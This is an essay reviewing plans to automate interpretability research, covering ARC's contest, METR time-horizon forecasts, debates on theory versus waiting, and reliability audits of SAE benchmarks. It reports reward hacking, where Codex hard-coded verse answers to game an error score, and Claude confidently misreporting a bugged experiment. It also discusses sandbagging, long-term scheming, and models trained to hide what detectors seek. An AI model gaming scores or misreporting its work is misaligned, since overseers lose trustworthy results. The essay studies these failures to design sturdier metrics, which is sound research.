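ARC encourages contestants to use language models as much as they like. It says it now looks possible to make progress on some of its core problems by repeatedly improving a well-defined score, and it wants to be ready as language models get better at this. It also warns that contestants could cheat by tampering with the program that counts computation.

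The organisers have since relied less on the score alone. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* prohibits computation that the counter does not measure, which the first phase only penalised. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* describe extra prizes, awarded at ARC's discretion, for methods that improve understanding. For these prizes, ARC is less interested in entries that depend heavily on sampling, fine-tuned constants or opaque code optimised by a language model. So even for a problem this precise, ARC wants people to judge which ideas are worth keeping. The second phase closes on 17 October 2026, so the final ranking is not yet available.

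The contest uses random networks, which have learned nothing. ARC hopes to extend its methods to trained networks by tracking how structure appears during training, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that ARC's researchers do not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the organization about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He is also hiring someone to lead the automation of ARC's research.

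### What the search might find

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* estimates how far the search would get if it succeeded in producing methods far better than those people have developed. The percentages describe the level at which progress would stall for a year after the first success.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| A full translation of the network into concepts that people use | 5% |
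| New kinds of features, circuits or other structures that account for much of the network's performance | 35% |
| A collection of separate tools for particular tasks, with no systematic insight | 25% |
| Better black-box methods, which beat interpretability on every task | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

These are one person's guesses, but they expose a weakness in the plan. The author gives 40% to the two outcomes that would produce a systematic account of the network, and another 40% to outcomes in which the search raises the score without producing one. The reward doesn't depend on whether people learn anything from v. The author thinks researchers could prevent the less useful outcomes by adding a form of surprise accounting or penalising long descriptions of the network. In that case the held-out tasks would need some of ARC's theory after all.

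Even the 35% outcome would help with some safety problems more than others. The author expects it to help distinguish deliberate underperformance from ordinary failure. One of the proposed tasks is to determine how well a model could perform with the best possible prompt, and the structures useful for this seem to overlap with those that would reveal a model holding back.

Long-term scheming is harder for the method to capture. Suppose a model pursues a goal over activity ten times longer than any input used in the search. The method was rewarded for explaining shorter pieces of behaviour, so there is no clear reason for it to represent the long-term goal efficiently. Researchers could include longer inputs, but each run would take more compute, and they would need to know roughly how far ahead a scheming model might plan.

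### Checking the forecast

The author expects AI to take over open-ended interpretability research, including the invention of new paradigms, between 2027 and 2030, with 66% confidence. The forecast is based on time horizons, which are how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The author assumes that open-ended interpretability research requires a horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours (one working week to about half a working year) and that horizons double every 100 to 250 days.

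The measurements come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, slightly faster than the author's fastest assumption. METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026.

The time needed to reach a longer horizon is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. Going from 16 to 40 hours takes log₂(40/16) ≈ 1.3 doublings, and going from 16 to 1,000 hours takes about 6. At 100 days per doubling, these take about 130 and 600 days.

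| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Reaches 40 hours | Reaches 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 89 days | July 2026 | August 2027 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 100 days | July 2026 | November 2027 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 250 days | February 2027 | April 2030 |
| 3 hours, autumn 2026 | 100 days | autumn 2027 | early 2029 |
| 3 hours, autumn 2026 | 250 days | spring 2029 | mid-2032 |

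The forecast looks reasonable, or even slightly cautious, on METR's figures. If the lower requirement of 40 hours were right and the recent pace had continued, AI would already have passed it. But *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR's current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, so the figures cannot confirm that AI has passed 40 hours.

The tasks are also a poor match for inventing a paradigm. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designs them to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, since an experienced person who already knows the project would be faster. METR has found that agents do much worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

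The 3-hour rows are an attempt to correct for this. OpenAI's success rates of 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and 35% on those of four to eight hours suggest a horizon of about three hours on its researchers' actual work. On that basis, AI would reach the required horizon between late 2027 and 2032. This correction is also crude, because OpenAI's rates are weak evidence about interpretability.

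The choice of success rate also matters. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the horizon for 80% success is always much shorter than the one for 50%, and more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. The estimates are uncertain even for older models. METR's data put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The top of that range is almost two doublings above the bottom, or about half a year of progress at the recent pace.

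*METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing power companies use.

The largest uncertainty is the range of 40 to 1,000 hours, because the author does not know how to convert the time researchers spend on a paper into a time horizon. If several people could have done parts of the work at the same time, perhaps only the longest sequential part should count. METR similarly does not treat a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Interpretability researchers who spend months alternating between guesses and experiments are much closer to doing one long task, which suggests that the upper part of the range is more realistic for new paradigms.

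## The case for theory first, for waiting, and for human understanding

The plans described so far leave different amounts of the work to AI, but they all assume that people should start organising interpretability research for AI now. Some researchers reject this because they think the field does not yet know what to automate. Others expect later agents to do the organising better than people can today. A third group wants people to understand neural networks, and doubts that a search run by AI would give them that understanding.

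### Theory first

In 2023 a researcher built a simple system at a weekend hackathon in which ChatGPT tried to say what individual neurons respond to. It found meaningful correlations for one or two neurons out of 50. The researcher thought the problem was the question more than the model, because asking which concept a neuron stands for assumes that it stands for one. The researcher concluded that the field needed much better theory before it could automate, and that AI would find it harder to supply that theory than to take over methods people had already settled.

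The exchange began with the claim that only automated and black-box interpretability approaches were worth developing. The other participant agreed that automation should rest on scientific theories of neural networks, but thought that many such theories already existed and that researchers should combine these theories with their own observations. So they disagreed about whether the existing theory was good enough to build on.

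A participant in another debate about automating alignment research argued that automation is fairly easy once people understand a bottleneck in science, and that the main mistake is to automate without understanding it. The participant's example was the thermometer. A device that touched an object and reported "quite hot", as a person might, would automate an observation but be of little use. Thermometers are useful because people discovered that a single number predicts which of two objects will warm up when they touch. In interpretability, the missing discovery might be the right unit of study.

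Some people think automating too early would be dangerous as well as wasteful. One reply to *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* warns that if people automate empirical safety research without its theoretical and philosophical foundations, AI systems will probably start improving themselves before anyone has a framework that could hold up for superintelligence. The reply says automated interpretability is especially likely to cause this. It doesn't explain why, but *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* (2026) suggests that a better theory of a model's internals would also help people make models more capable.

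Automated research could also mislead people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even agents that don't intend sabotage could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments, because alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. In interpretability, for example, agents might label every feature in a large dictionary and lead developers to think they understood the model, even though the features were the wrong units of analysis.

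Those who favour preparing now can answer that much of their software would survive a change of theory. The usual labelling procedure works for both neurons and SAE features, so a team that built a neuron-labelling pipeline in 2023 and then switched to SAE features would have needed new labels but could have kept most of its code.

Scores are less likely to stay useful when the field changes what it studies. A score for neuron labels rewards good labels even if neurons are the wrong thing to study, and agents that optimise it will keep producing them. This is a problem for people preparing the field for automation, who have better reasons to invest in metrics than in software. Hobbhahn thinks the main way to prepare for automating the search for new paradigms is to get extremely clear about how to evaluate an entirely new approach, but his impression is that people have struggled with this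 for about five years.

Carlsmith answers the worry about foundations by proposing to start with research that people can check through experiments or formal methods. He is most optimistic about automating this kind of research, and he would use a huge amount of it to help automate conceptual research safely. The hackathon gives his proposal some support. The researcher already suspected that neurons were the wrong unit, but a weekend of crude automation made the problem impossible to ignore.

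AI that can prove theorems easily might also speed up theory, because researchers could quickly test what follows from a proposed definition. In a 2026 discussion of this idea, one participant thought the problem of splitting networks into circuits was fairly close to a usable formal statement. Sceptics replied that good concepts are scarcer than proofs, and one pointed out that theory has contributed little to deep learning over the past twenty years.

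Theory can be a form of preparation. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that people can direct later AI systems to finish a half-developed theory, whereas without one they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. The post is mainly about subjects like decision theory, and predicts that interpretability will be useful sooner, but the argument also applies to interpretability's unsettled definitions. One commenter thought that short timelines would still make such work about a tenth as useful, and worried that a flawed theory would entrench bad ideas in the AI systems that inherited it.

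### Waiting for better agents

Hobbhahn concedes that better AI will make most of the preparation obsolete, and people who prefer to wait doubt that the preparation will be useful for long enough to justify the effort. A commenter on the 2026 ranking of safety fields argued that models already have the technical knowledge they need and lack only a general ability to do exploratory research, so AI will automate all the fields at about the same time. If so, an interpretability toolkit would help little before models gain that ability, and agents could write their own tools afterwards.

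An interpretability researcher makes a related argument that future AI could do much of their own work, and that people may not strictly need that work to use the first very capable systems safely. If both are true, it makes sense to do the work later, when AI can speed it up. Until then, researchers could work on ways to use those early systems safely, or on problems that are hard to hand over to AI. The researcher's example is defining what counts as a good explanation, after which AI could safely search for explanations that fit the definition. People who favor preparing now would also welcome that work, so the two sides disagree mainly about software and routine experiments.

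The same researcher saw reasons not to wait completely. Concepts are difficult to develop without some experiments, and forecasts of what AI will automate first are unreliable.

Some evidence also suggests that human-designed procedures can hinder AI researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is about using Claude to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems smarter than people. *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, a secondhand summary, reports that nine copies of Claude explored in parallel and did worse when they had to follow prescriptive workflows. With little structure, they designed small preliminary tests before committing to large runs. If interpretability agents behave the same way, giving them a carefully built pipeline could produce worse results than giving them none.

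But the summary also lists problems caused by too little preparation. Agents that started from identical prompts converged on the same mediocre ideas, and evaluation in only one domain led to overfitting. People could fix these problems by supplying varied starting points and broader tests, so the study supports Hobbhahn's proposed metrics and project ideas more than his proposed pipelines.

Preparers reply that partial automation is already useful. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether agents can train models to be less deceptive, less flattering and less willing to comply with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). According to the summary's headline, Claude beat human researchers by a factor of four. Anthropic chose this work partly because public benchmarks can measure success and because people's time still limited progress. Such studies are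 weak evidence about interpretability, but they show why preparers want benchmarks before agents are perfect.

Waiting could also delay the arrival of useful agents. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (2026) forecasts that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research, because capabilities research has clearer feedback and relies more on engineering than on new insights. The author spent about a week on the forecast and warns that it is very uncertain. But if the explanation is right, people could automate safety research sooner by building benchmarks for it than by waiting for agents to improve on their own.

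Some people who favor preparing now accept part of the case for waiting. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, a passage from a July 2025 post, suggests writing a proposal for an engineering-heavy project but postponing the project itself. In its example, a researcher could spend seven months on one big project, or spend six months on ten small projects and then finish the big one in two months with better agents. The second plan takes one month longer and produces ten extra results, but it works only if agents improve enough in half a year to cut a seven-month job to two months. The post makes an exception for big projects that substantially advance other work, such as ControlArena, a set of environments for testing ways to control untrusted AI.

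### Understanding that people hold

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, says that the goal is to fully understand how neural networks work. He compares this to using a debugger. A programmer who adds print statements to a faulty program learns a little from each run and may form a confused picture of the fault. With a debugger, the programmer can see the program's internal state and suddenly realise that many assumptions were wrong. Interpretability could help in the same way when a model's behaviour does not reveal whether it is scheming.

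Gao's other reason is that future AI will probably be very different from today's models. To judge which changes might break a safety method, developers need to know why it works, not just that it works.

An interpretability method chosen because it scored best on a single metric might not give developers this kind of knowledge, and neither might an AI that reads weights directly. Developers could use either to catch a misbehaving model, but they would have to trust it because it has worked so far, which is the same kind of reason they now have for trusting the model.

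Gao is nevertheless enthusiastic about scores. One test he likes replaces a feature's real activations with activations predicted from its explanation, and checks whether the model still performs as well. Another checks whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour when researchers disrupt the rest of the network. He says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. This creates a bad incentive, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test may do much harder work for a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones. Gao thinks the field should solve this by valuing rigour more.

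He cites a circuit from 2022 as a measure of progress. It explained how a small language model picks the right name to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit had more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and did not cover the MLPs. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and a researcher can often understand one fully in a day. However, OpenAI trained new models to have simple circuits, whereas the 2022 circuit came from a model that already existed. Randomly chosen parts of the new models are also much harder to interpret than the circuits the team selected.

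Gao's next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He would design good metrics and repeatedly improve a model's scores on them, and agents could share that work.

A commenter on the essay doubts that full understanding is possible and considers several weaker versions of the goal. Nobody could answer arbitrary questions about a large AI system unaided, because the system has absorbed too much of the world's detail for one person to hold. Even with plenty of time for each question, a person could be certain of an answer only if no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturned it. One could settle for answers that are much more reliable than those from other methods, but even this is hard because when researchers remove one component, others may compensate. Suppose one component adds 3 points to the score for the right answer and a later one adds 1.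 If removing the first makes the later one add 3 instead of 1, the total falls only from 4 to 3, and the first component appears to contribute 1 point instead of 3.

The commenter also asks why anyone should still call this last version ambitious. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering towards safety problems on which it could measure progress with proxy tasks. Wiblin reports that Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders and a member of that team, thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead, because the barriers can't be overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level AI. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) responds to both camps. It agrees with the pragmatists that the field needs to ground its work in real behaviour and data, but argues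 that each camp misses something.

Another commenter defends Gao by arguing that pragmatic methods are limited. If developers train a model until a detector stops raising alarms, they may teach it to hide whatever the detector was built to find, whereas someone who understood the cause could correct the problem directly. The commenter thinks the ambitious programme might still succeed in time, partly because AI could do much of the labour and present work could prepare for that. This is one of the better arguments for human understanding, but it relies on automation and holds only if the explanations end up in a form that people can use.

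Even then, the algorithms that networks learn have to be simple enough for people to follow. Some theorists treat this as a conjecture on which the whole project depends. Gao admits that full understanding might not be possible, but thinks the benefits would be large enough to justify trying.

### Plans for the coming year

People who put theory first would spend the next year defining a feature and a good explanation, and testing those definitions on toy networks. They would use automated labelling mainly to find out where a theory fails. They should reconsider if agents using today's methods discover a new unit of study that explains networks better than neurons or SAE features do.

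People who favor waiting would write proposals, finish small projects and study how to use strong AI safely, but postpone building large pieces of software. Researchers could test this position by giving each new model the same interpretability tasks with and without prepared tools. Waiting would look like a mistake if the tools kept helping through several generations of models, but if their advantage disappeared with each new release, researchers should stop building them.

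Gao and his allies would train more interpretable small models and adopt stricter tests. If agents used a lot of computation on a GPT-1-sized network and the strictest tests still returned zero, that would count heavily against Gao's programme. Its critics should become more optimistic if people who had studied an explanation of such a network could predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations without help from an AI, and the same methods then worked on a larger network.

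## Scores for feature labels and feature dictionaries

Handing interpretability work to agents requires scores that still measure quality after an agent has made thousands of attempts to raise them. Labelling features and training feature dictionaries are the tasks with the most developed scores, and researchers have recently let agents optimise some of these scores and audited others. So far, the scores can usually separate bad work from decent work, but they are much less reliable for choosing between two decent results, as an agent must each time it keeps or discards a small change.

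### How a label gets its score

In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, released open-source software for labelling SAE features, building on a 2023 method by Steven Bills and colleagues. It follows the same steps as the labelling subtask described earlier. One language model, the explainer, reads texts in which the feature fires (has a nonzero activation) and writes a short label. A second, the scorer, uses the label to predict where the feature fires in new texts, including some where it never fires. A program then compares the predictions with the real activations.

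In simulation, the original scoring method, the scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the program computes the correlation with the real activations. In detection, a version from EleutherAI that takes less compute, the scorer only predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a text. Detection scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores across many labels.

EleutherAI discusses a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The table shows detection applied to three possible labels for it, using invented texts and assuming the scorer makes no mistakes.

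| Text | Feature fires? | Label: "stop" | Label: "stop" after "don't" | Label: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop the music | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The rain won't stop | yes | yes | no | yes |
| You don't stop learning at 18 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The recipe needs two eggs | no | no | no | no |
| Parliament met on Tuesday | no | no | no | no |
| She painted the door green | no | no | no | no |
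| Correct predictions | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The vague label "stop" scores 6 of 6, higher than the narrow label, because the word appears in none of the texts where the feature is inactive. If the researcher replaces those texts with "The bus stop is closed", "Please stop shouting" and "We stop for lunch at noon", the vague label's score falls to 3 of 6, while the other two labels' scores stay the same.

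Treated as a classifier, the vague label has high recall, meaning it finds most of the real cases, but low precision, meaning many of its positive predictions are wrong. Randomly chosen texts rarely include the close counterexamples that expose low precision.

Simulation has the same weakness. Suppose the feature fires equally strongly on 10 uses of "stop" in 1,000 words of text, and "stop" appears twice more in other contexts. A scorer with the vague label predicts activity on all 12, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity is still 0.91. If "stop" appears ten more times instead of two, the correlation falls to 0.70, so the same label can look excellent or mediocre depending on the texts.

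EleutherAI tried several ways to test precision. In fuzzing, the program marks words in each text, and the scorer has to spot the wrong marks. The scorer did very badly on the wrongly marked texts, even though the wrong marks were placed at random. In another test, a language model wrote ten texts to fit each label, and for a significant fraction of the labels, the texts didn't activate the feature. The approach that best fits the "stop" example takes counterexamples from texts that activate features with similar directions, but EleutherAI considered its version unfinished.

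These choices matter more once an agent starts optimising for the score. EleutherAI suggested showing the explainer its own scores and new examples so that it could improve a label over several rounds. If the counterexamples are random, this feedback won't lead the explainer to narrow the label "stop", which already has a perfect score.

A correct label can also score badly. One feature in EleutherAI's study fired on an apparently unrelated mix of function words and punctuation, but it made words like "she" and "her" more likely to come next. The label "promotes gendered pronouns" describes the feature well but barely helps a scorer predict where it fires.

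High label scores do not show that training found anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that dictionaries with random features matched trained SAEs on label scores and some other standard tests. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new kind of SAE also train three versions with part of the network frozen, and report whether the new SAE beats them.

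### What SAEBench measures

The usual way to compare dictionaries follows from how researchers train them. Sparsity is the average number of active entries, often written L0. To measure reconstruction, researchers can replace the network's real activations with the SAE's version and check how much worse it predicts the next token:

loss score = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the unmodified network's prediction error, H* is the error when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is the error when the activations are set to zero. If these errors are 3.0, 3.3 and 12.0, the score is (3.3 − 12) / (3 − 12) ≈ 0.97.

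An SAE can do well on both reconstruction and sparsity and still have bad features. Suppose one feature fires on words that start with S and another on the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can activate one fewer feature by building the S direction into the "short" feature and switching off the S feature for that word. The activations become sparser, but the S feature now has an exception that its label doesn't reveal. This is called feature absorption.

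In *SAEBench* (2024), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues therefore measure a dictionary in several ways. The current version has eight evaluations.

| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction and sparsity | How well the SAE rebuilds activations, and with how many active entries |
| Feature absorption | How often an entry for a general concept fails because a narrower entry has replaced it |
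| Automated interpretability | How well labels predict where entries fire |
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier that can use only a few entries detects a concept |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether switching off the entries for gender, for example, stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off the entries for one concept damages only the classifier for that concept |
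| RAVEL | Whether changing some entries can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still knows that Parisians speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some entries removes dangerous biological knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact |

To compute SCR, for example, researchers train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it learns to use gender. They then switch off the SAE entries most related to gender and test the classifier on balanced data. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 90%, the score is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5.

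Karvonen and colleagues used SAEBench to compare more than 200 SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs did best on several evaluations, although their reconstruction was slightly worse for a given sparsity. A Matryoshka SAE consists of nested dictionaries. For example, its first 128 entries have to reconstruct the activations alone, then the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary, which encourages the early entries to represent general concepts. The other designs, most of them developed to improve reconstruction, often performed similarly. Because the best SAE depends on the use, the team chose not to combine the results into one number. Separate results are more informative for people, but an agent needs a rule for deciding whether a mixed result is an improvement.

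### Building data from known features

All these evaluations are indirect because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations built from a dictionary of 16,384 known features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. For each sample, a program chooses which features are present, gives each a strength, and adds up the scaled directions, as in the toy network where "cat" plus "chair" produced (2, 1, 1).

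The program copies some of the complications of real concepts. Most features belong to trees in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can appear only with its parent, such as "dog". Some features tend to appear together, and some are much more common than others. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 entries, because researchers expect real dictionaries to have fewer entries than a language model has features.

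Each entry is paired with the known feature whose direction is closest to its own. The main score, F1, combines the entry's precision and recall as a detector of that feature:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the entry fires 80 times, 72 of them correctly, and the feature is present 90 times, precision is 72/80 = 0.9, recall is 72/90 = 0.8, and F1 is about 0.85. The benchmark reports the average over all entries.

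Several entries can be paired with the same feature, so a dictionary in which all 4,096 entries detected one easy feature almost perfectly would have an excellent average F1. The benchmark therefore also reports how many different features the entries cover, and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). The MCC pairs each entry with a different feature and measures how closely their directions agree, from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for identical ones.

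The best SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, a Matryoshka SAE, had an F1 of 0.88, while simple probes reached 0.97. The probes had an advantage because they learned from the correct answers, which SAEs never receive.

The benchmark also showed that a good reconstruction score can be misleading. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active entries one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor F1 and MCC. When the researchers made the feature directions overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features less well, because they were using accidental overlaps to fit the activations. Earlier tests on real language models had already found that these SAEs reconstruct well and score poorly on SAEBench, but researchers could not trace the cause because the true features were unknown.

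Comparisons can remain unsettled even when the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues also tested four designs on SynthSAEBench, with their own training settings and a slightly different measure of agreement between directions, and Matryoshka SAEs came last. The benchmark also assumes that every feature is a single direction, which may be false for some concepts in real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may have properties nobody thought to include in the benchmark.

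### Claude's two days on the benchmark

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (March 2026) describes an attempt by David Chanin, one of the two researchers behind SynthSAEBench, to automate the next step, improving the SAEs themselves. Chanin wrote a task file and ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a loop, with a prompt telling it to follow the file. In each round Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained SAEs and wrote a report. Training one SAE took about 20 minutes on a single GPU. Chanin watched the results and occasionally edited the file's list of ideas.

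F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and reached 0.97, matching the probes, within another day. MCC also rose, from 0.78 to 0.84, so Claude had not simply exploited the duplicate loophole. Five changes contributed to the final result.

| Change | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Start training with more active entries and gradually reduce the number | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried without a hint |
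| Limit how the nested levels of a Matryoshka SAE influence each other during training | An option in Chanin's code, which Chanin hinted at |
| Refine the encoding in an extra step (LISTA) | Claude adapted it from a 2010 paper |
| Give more weight to badly reconstructed samples | Claude adapted it from a paper on rare concepts; the gain was very small |
| Sort entries by how often they fire before forming the nested levels | Chanin's idea, which Claude implemented |

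Of these, LISTA most surprised Chanin, who had not known the method. The SAE encodes the activations as usual and keeps the strongest entries. It then subtracts its reconstruction from the original activations, encodes the remainder, multiplies the result by 0.3 and adds it to the first encoding. Finally, it selects the strongest entries again. For example, if the remainder suggests that an entry is 0.5 too low, adding the second encoding raises it by 0.15.

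One extra step worked best. With more than three, the SAE reconstructed the activations better but tracked the known features worse, as with Matching Pursuit. An agent with only a reconstruction score would have kept adding steps.

Claude's contribution was real but limited. Chanin thought an expert in both SAEs and older dictionary-learning methods would probably find the LISTA idea obvious, and a commenter pointed out that interpretability researchers had already used related algorithms in 2024. Claude also tended to stay with the first ideas that worked. In one round, its experiment tested nothing because of a bug, but Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. It found the bug only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. A score would not have revealed this error, because a good idea that an agent wrongly rejects never appears in the results.

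In a comment on the post, Bart Bussmann, an SAE researcher, reported that a group of Claude agents had reached an F1 of 0.989 on the same benchmark two weeks earlier. Their method leaves training unchanged. After the SAE encodes an activation, the method checks each active entry and switches off the roughly one third that do not help the reconstruction. The agents' score is higher than the probes' 0.97, which Chanin had treated as a ceiling. This may be because a probe detects one feature at a time, while the check takes the other active entries into account.

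### Noise, or a fit to one artificial world?

Another commenter on Chanin's post suspected that many gains from automated research are noise, because agents try far more ideas than people do and some will score well by luck. The commenter's team had found, in an earlier project on automated probe research, that a large early improvement was due to chance. The commenter added that in a well-known automated experiment on training language models, the last change counted as an improvement was a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. Chanin agreed that much of the gain from this kind of research would be noise, probably including some in this study, but thought the research would be worthwhile even if only one result in ten were useful.

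Random variation probably explains little of the total gain in F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with five different seeds, the spread in F1 was too small to see on their graphs for most designs, and a rise of 0.09 is far larger than that spread. Random variation could account for the smallest changes in F1, such as the one from giving extra weight to badly reconstructed samples.

Some of the gain more likely comes from Claude's changes fitting this particular artificial model. Memorising samples is useless because the program can generate unlimited new ones, but all of them share the same 16,384 features, with the same trees and frequencies. A setting like the multiplier of 0.3 may be right only for that arrangement. Chanin suspected this and planned a set of artificial models with different properties.

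Chanin also tested the changes on real language models with SAEBench, but the results were inconclusive. LISTA seemed to break with the multiplier of 0.3, and with smaller multipliers Chanin could not distinguish its effect from noise. The scores were also inconsistent, with TPP sometimes rising while SCR fell. A proper test needed many SAEs with different seeds and sparsities, and the cost was hard for an independent researcher to justify. Bussmann had not tried his method on SAEBench.

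### Testing the tests

Two months later, Chanin (2026) examined six of the SAEBench evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He checked whether each score changes when only the random seed changes, improves as an SAE trains, and agrees with the ground truth on artificial data.

For the seed test, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same published SAE, so any difference between the runs is noise. From the size of this noise, Chanin calculated that two single-run scores must differ by about 3.9 times the standard deviation before a researcher can trust the difference.

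| Score | Average | Smallest trustworthy difference |
|---|---|---|
| Newer sparse probing, 5 entries | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 entry | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 entries switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 entries switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The threshold for this version of TPP is almost as large as the score. The newer sparse probing score uses 113 datasets instead of five and was the most reliable in the audit.

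Chanin saved SAEs at many points during training. With 500 entries switched off, SCR and TPP scores got worse as training continued, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. An agent that optimised these scores could learn to stop training early.

Chanin then compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained from three seeds, which is close to the comparison an agent makes when it adjusts a setting. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only 7 of 34 measurements, and four of those were basic measures of reconstruction. On nine others, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds. The scores agreed moderately on how to rank SAEs with very different designs (average rank correlation 0.44), but hardly at all on how to rank the similar Matryoshka variants (0.08).

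To compare the scores with the truth, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and added a perfect dictionary built from the known features. At their standard settings, SCR ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, and TPP had almost no correlation with MCC. Sparse probing tracked MCC fairly well, but on the simplest tasks its accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

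These results help explain why Claude's improvements were hard to confirm. When TPP rose and SCR fell, neither change meant much. The newer sparse probing is more trustworthy, but its scores differed only slightly between the Matryoshka variants, so an improvement from a single change might be hard to detect on a real model.

Chanin could not check the label score against the truth, because artificial features have no meaning that a language model could describe. The seed test shows that the label score is stable, but a stable score can still be wrong. In the "stop" example, the vague label would get the same high score every time if the counterexamples were always random. The audit is also limited because its test of correctness relies on Chanin's artificial data and its training comparisons come from a single language model.

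### Agents that memorised the answers

The dictionary experiments do not show how an agent behaves when cheating is easy. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) tested this outside interpretability in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*. Agents had to write a program for the researchers' Quran memorisation app that would identify the verses in a noisy speech transcript and split the transcript by verse.

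The team gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, the same instructions and the same nearly empty program. Each agent had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments. The score was the sum of several kinds of error, so lower was better, and the starting program scored 2.0. The agents could see their errors and the expected answers for all 258 recordings.

Codex reached an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude. But its three final programs contained 39, 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, and one matched a single garbled transcript directly to its answer. Claude's programs contained none. Codex was only modestly ahead until Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, and much of Codex's final lead came from special cases it added later. The instructions did not forbid such special cases.

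For a second study, the team kept 107 recordings for a final test, told the agents that it existed, removed the expected answers from the error reports and isolated the runs from each other. The hard-coded answers disappeared. Codex's programs did better than Claude's at the main task on the new recordings, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121, so the memorised answers had been hiding a good general method. However, the test had only two recordings that were not recitations, and in one run Codex mistook one of them for a recitation. Codex lost 0.5 points for this mistake, which gave it the worse average on the full score.

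Each agent had only three runs, and the team changed four things at once, so it is unclear which change mattered most. Still, the study shows what can happen when an agent sees the same limited set of answers many times. SCR and TPP use only two datasets each, so an agent that spent weeks trying to raise its scores on them would be in a similar position, even if it could not write the answers directly into an SAE.

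### What the defences would have caught

People, including some who replied to Hobbhahn's post, have proposed three main defences: held-out data, version numbers for metrics, and paying or assigning somebody to break the metric. The table applies them to the failures above.

| Failure | Held-out data | Version numbers | Trying to break the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex hard-coded verse numbers | Yes | No | Yes, by submitting a list of answers |
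| The vague label "stop" got full marks | Only with close counterexamples | No | Yes, by submitting deliberately broad labels |
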